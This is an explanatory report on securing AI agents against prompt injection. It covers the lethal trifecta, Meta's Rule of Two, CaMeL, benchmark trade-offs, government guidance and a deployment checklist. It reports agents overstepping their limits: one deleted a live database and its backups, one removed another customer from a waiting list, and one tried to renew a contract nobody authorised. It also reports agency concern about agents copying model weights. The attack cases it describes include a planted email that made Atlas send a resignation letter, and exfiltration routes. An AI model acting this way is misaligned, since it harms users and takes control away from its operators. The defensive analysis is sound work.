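Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is at risk of data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. An email assistant usually has all three, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail or display an image from an outside address.

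An attacker can steal data through an AI assistant only if the assistant can open private data, reads text from outside the company, and can send output outside the company. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Without access to private data, the assistant has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text that the company wrote, an attacker can't give it instructions. If its output can't leave the company, an assistant that follows an attacker's instructions can only show the secret to an employee who could already see it.

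A single tool can combine exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and a way to send that data out. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which could read public issue reports that anyone can file, open private code, and propose changes in a way that exposed the private code. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. Users who connect tools from several makers can't rely on that, because no single vendor controls the combination.

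The trifecta describes theft only. An agent with no way out can still delete files or give its user a false summary.

### Twenty tries against a 95% defence

Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks and calls that figure a failing grade in web security. If a model resists 95% of injections, for example, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once.

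| Share of injections the model resists | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries | Tries needed for a better than even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 14 |
| 99% | 18% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 693 |

The calculation assumes that each try has the same chance of success regardless of earlier tries. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. Jain and colleagues found that an attacker stopped succeeding when they took away its memory. The formula overestimates an attacker's chances when the tries all resemble one another. In the extreme case, injections might always succeed in 5% of situations and never in the others. The model would still resist 95% of injections overall, but 20 tries in one situation would have the same 5% chance of success as a single try. A vendor that notices the failures and closes the attacker's account also lowers the odds.

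If the application never loads images from outside addresses, attackers cannot steal data through an image address, even if the model follows every injected instruction. This blocks only that route, though, and SearchLeak showed that when a vendor closes off one permitted service, attackers can use another.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

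The agencies also describe a hypothetical purchasing agent. A company gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out these actions. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

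Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy that can't be fixed completely. A company should therefore consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

David C also describes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have its privileges reduced to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the tools the company would give the stranger, so almost none. This works well for summaries, which need no tools, but badly for a request to deal with the whole inbox, because the assistant's privileges would have to drop to those of the least trusted sender.

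### Limits in code, and questions to a person

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. For example, a payment system that rejects any transfer above a threshold is an enforced control, while a second model that reads the agent's plan and recommends asking a person is an advisory check. OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically, and that companies should put each limit as close as possible to the effect it prevents. Perplexity placed a limit this way when it stopped Comet from opening local files, although it then had to fix ways to bypass the block.

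OpenAI's example of a coding agent shows how such limits work together. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug, and a file in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent has permission to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may waste the developer's time, but the harmful changes don't reach customers.

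An action can pass every fixed limit and still fall outside the agent's task. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to avoid delaying the invoices. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under the threshold, so every technical check passes. But a renewal is a new contract, and nobody authorised the agent to sign one. OpenAI proposes tying the agent's authority to the task and requiring someone's approval for any new commitment.

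Code also has to enforce the request for approval. Atlas had only a standing instruction to ask before sending a message, and Zenity's researchers persuaded the model that the user had already agreed. The person also needs to see what they are approving. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the record or account it touches, and the destination, because the name of a familiar service gives them little information. Even if the person reviews outgoing messages carefully, the agent can still leak sensitive records it has already read if it has another way to send them.

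### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. The third property is broader than in Willison's trifecta, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or places orders.

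Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam email with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox to the attacker.

| What Email-Bot gives up | How it then works | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The email never reaches the model |
| Private data | It runs without real data, for example in a test environment | The model may obey but has nothing worth taking |
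| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The model may obey, but the message doesn't reach the attacker |

Only the option in the last row looks practical for a real email assistant. An assistant that ignores strangers would miss emails from new customers and still trust an attacker who had taken over a friend's account. An assistant without access to real mail couldn't do its job.

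An agent can change configuration during a session, but only in a safe order. It might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This restriction must be permanent because any malicious text from the web remains in the model's context. An agent that needs all three properties at once must work under supervision, normally with a person approving its actions.

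Meta acknowledges that some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as background jobs where constant approval would defeat the purpose. It hopes that other AI agents will eventually do the approving, but the last safeguard would then be another model, which an attacker might also fool. Meta also warns that users may approve a request without reading it. The rule doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's reply.

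### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the mail

The Rule of Two removes one of the agent's three properties. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, lets the agent keep all three but controls how they combine. David C calls the CaMeL paper one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design.

*CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, describes CaMeL as separating control flow (the sequence of actions) from data flow (the information that passes between them). An ordinary agent chooses its next action after reading an email, so the email can influence the choice. CaMeL decides the actions using only the user's request.

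Suppose a user asks for the printer supplier's latest invoice to go to the company's accountant.

1. A model that sees only this request writes a short program: find the supplier's latest invoice, look up the accountant in the address book, and send the invoice there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one step at a time.
3. If a step involves understanding an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model can return a piece of information, such as an invoice number, but can't add a step.
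4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of information came from and checks it against a policy before using a tool. The policy might forbid sending company documents to an address that came from a stranger's email.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, that instruction may completely control the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that forwards the inbox. The quarantined model could still return incorrect information, such as the wrong invoice number. The design also works poorly for requests such as "do what Anna asks in her email", because nobody can write the plan without reading the untrusted text.

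Any such restriction may stop the agent from doing legitimate work, so researchers check whether a defence reduces successful attacks without reducing the number of user tasks the agent completes. AgentDojo, a widely used test, has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, and plants an attacker's task in the data the agent will read. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that an agent without defences carried out the attacker's task in 54.53% of cases and the user's in 64.27%.

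*INFUSE* measured this trade-off on its own benchmark, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each of five models. It tested a simplified version of CaMeL that checked the agent's commands against a fixed policy derived from the user's request, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. This version barely changed the attack success rate and still prevented some useful work. *INFUSE* also tested an adapted version of Progent, which lets developers program which tools an agent may use and how. It reduced the agents' scores on the user's tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured.

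The researchers say these results apply to their own adaptations, so they are weak evidence of how well the full CaMeL works. The results do suggest that a company can't get the full design's protection by adopting only one part of it. They also show that strict permissions can remove most of an agent's usefulness, which may tempt companies to loosen them.

### What governments advise

In a post that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025, David C ranks fixed limits above techniques that make injection harder, such as marking outside content as data. He also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and against any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection. Companies should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may reveal the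 attack.

In May 2026, the six agencies behind ASD's guidance went further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A company that followed this strictly would not connect an agent to a mailbox full of contracts and personal data, though many companies already have. The agencies say that input controls, such as filters for prompt injection, can "partially mitigate" the risks.

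The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The fullest summary is Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls what it can reach, with network access denied by default where possible. It ranks network access on four levels, from unrestricted to no outside connection, with the model running locally. A company can also have a separate program add passwords and keys to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them. The NCSC tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone or on the safeguards built into a model.

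On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for companies deploying AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. It also wants fixed rules, separate from the agent's own decisions, to determine what the agent may do. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

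All of this supports fixing the application first, but it is expert judgement rather than measurement. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the NCSC helped write the May guidance as well as its own.

### What work on the model adds

An agent can do harm using only the permissions it needs for its job. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a planted email that made Atlas send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. An email agent has to be able to send email, and the chief executive is a legitimate recipient, so a list of approved addresses would have let the letter through. Unless a person checks every message, only the model's judgement can stop this kind of attack.

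Agents also do damage without any attacker. ASD (2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user had not approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. Better judgement in the model would help here, but simple limits also prevent some accidents. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* recounts how an agent at the software company PocketOS hit a credentials problem and deleted a live database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to delete things without asking.

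Filters are worth having against casual attackers, because defenders can train a filter to recognise the few dozen templates that most injections on web pages copy. The skilled attackers who broke published filters would get through, but their practice attempts may still trigger alerts from the filter.

Developers can also test their models with access that outsiders lack. OpenAI trained a model to attack Atlas. Each time this model tried a draft injection in simulation, it received a full record of Atlas's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. The attacking model learned to lead Atlas through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and used strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported.

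Besides retraining Atlas, OpenAI used these records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The company's post includes no success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. Zenity reported its WhatsApp and Amazon attacks on Atlas less than three weeks after the post. OpenAI says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult.

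Training also has side effects. *PromptArmor* excluded one family of specially trained models from its comparison because they did poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack, largely because they had become worse at following instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that larger versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 were generally better at following users' instructions, but this may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

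### An order of work for a company deploying an assistant

Most companies that deploy an assistant rent its model from a vendor. They control the application and the permissions but can't retrain the model. For them, a sensible order is:

1. **List the assistants.** Record who is responsible for each one, what it can read, what it can do without asking, and where it can send data. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs begins the same way. This comes first because it is cheap and nobody can restrict access they don't know about.
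2. **Repair ordinary flaws.** These include pages that need no login, shared secrets, outdated components and unsafe database commands. Attackers already exploit such flaws in AI products, don't have to fool a model to do so, and can't continue once the company has made a proper repair.
3. **Take away data and tools the assistant doesn't need.** This usually requires no new software, and it limits the damage from every later failure, including the agent's own mistakes.
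4. **Close the ways out.** Deny network access by default, stop the display from loading outside images, and check whether any permitted site will fetch other addresses. This is easier after the third step, because an assistant with fewer tools has fewer exits.
5. **Require approval for actions that are hard to reverse,** such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and enforce it in code. People stop reading requests if they get too many, so the company should first remove the actions nobody needs.
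6. **Keep records and practise stopping the agent.** OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave its access tokens working, and that cancelling the tokens doesn't halt work already under way, so staff must be able to do both. This ranks below prevention because nobody can call back data that has left.
7. **Strengthen the model's resistance.** Choose a model that does well against adaptive attacks, turn on the vendor's filters, and test the finished product with repeated attempts.

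The last item has the lowest budget priority, but it doesn't have to be done last. Turning on a filter may take minutes, and the company has to choose a model at the start anyway. As the Gray Swan contest showed, attacks succeed much more often against some models than others, so a company can gain a lot just by choosing well. After that, it can do little more to the model, but it can keep improving the application.

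The published cases mostly support this order. The second step would have protected McKinsey's Lilli, the second or third would have prevented the worst of BodySnatcher, and the fourth would have stopped EchoLeak. The fifth would have stopped the WhatsApp messages, but it would not have stopped the resignation letter if the company required approval only for mail to outsiders. A company whose agent mainly takes actions like sending that letter, such as granting refunds or answering complaints, has reason to spend more on the seventh step.

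### Three cases in which the order changes

For a company that builds frontier models, improving the model becomes the top priority. Some of its attackers are users who want dangerous information. The model's answer to them is the harm, so blocking outbound data channels would not prevent it. Better training also benefits every product that uses the model, while a fix to one application protects only that application.

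Such a developer also has to contain its own agents while it trains and tests them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for this. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this definition excludes prompt injection, because an agent that obeys an injection is following someone's instructions.

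The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They particularly worry that an agent might copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. They recommend measures any security team would know: minimal access, single-use machines, lists of permitted network addresses, and a quick way to cut an agent off. A frontier developer therefore does the third and fourth steps as well, but must do them before training or testing begins rather than when it has a product to deploy.

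**A publisher of open weights** must do almost everything it can before release, starting with deciding whether to release the weights at all. People who download the model run it in their own applications, where the publisher can't block the routes by which data leaves, require approval for actions or keep records. The publisher also can't recall the copies, and anyone can train the safeguards away.

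Microsoft repeatedly had one team attack its open Phi-3 models and others fix the problems it found. When the red team later tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the model's refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well, although Microsoft had done the final training only in English. This kind of work protects people who use the model as published, but it doesn't stop someone from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. The publisher should therefore also test what the model can do without them, and use the results to decide whether to release it.

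A vendor whose product is a classifier, such as a phishing detector or an automatic ad checker, should first improve its accuracy under attack. The classifier has no tools to take away, and it does harm by giving the wrong answer. An attacker succeeds as soon as it accepts a fraudulent page as genuine.

The vendor should still deal with simple tricks first. The phishers that Apruzzese and colleagues studied got past a detector by cropping and stretching logos, and a vendor should make sure its product can handle such changes before it pays for defences against attacks computed with gradients. It can also slow attackers down at the application level by returning only a verdict and limiting how many samples a customer can submit. Nasr and colleagues' search program used filters' confidence scores to measure which attempts were getting closer to success. Neither measure will work if the vendor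 publishes the classifier's weights, because attackers can then run their own copy.
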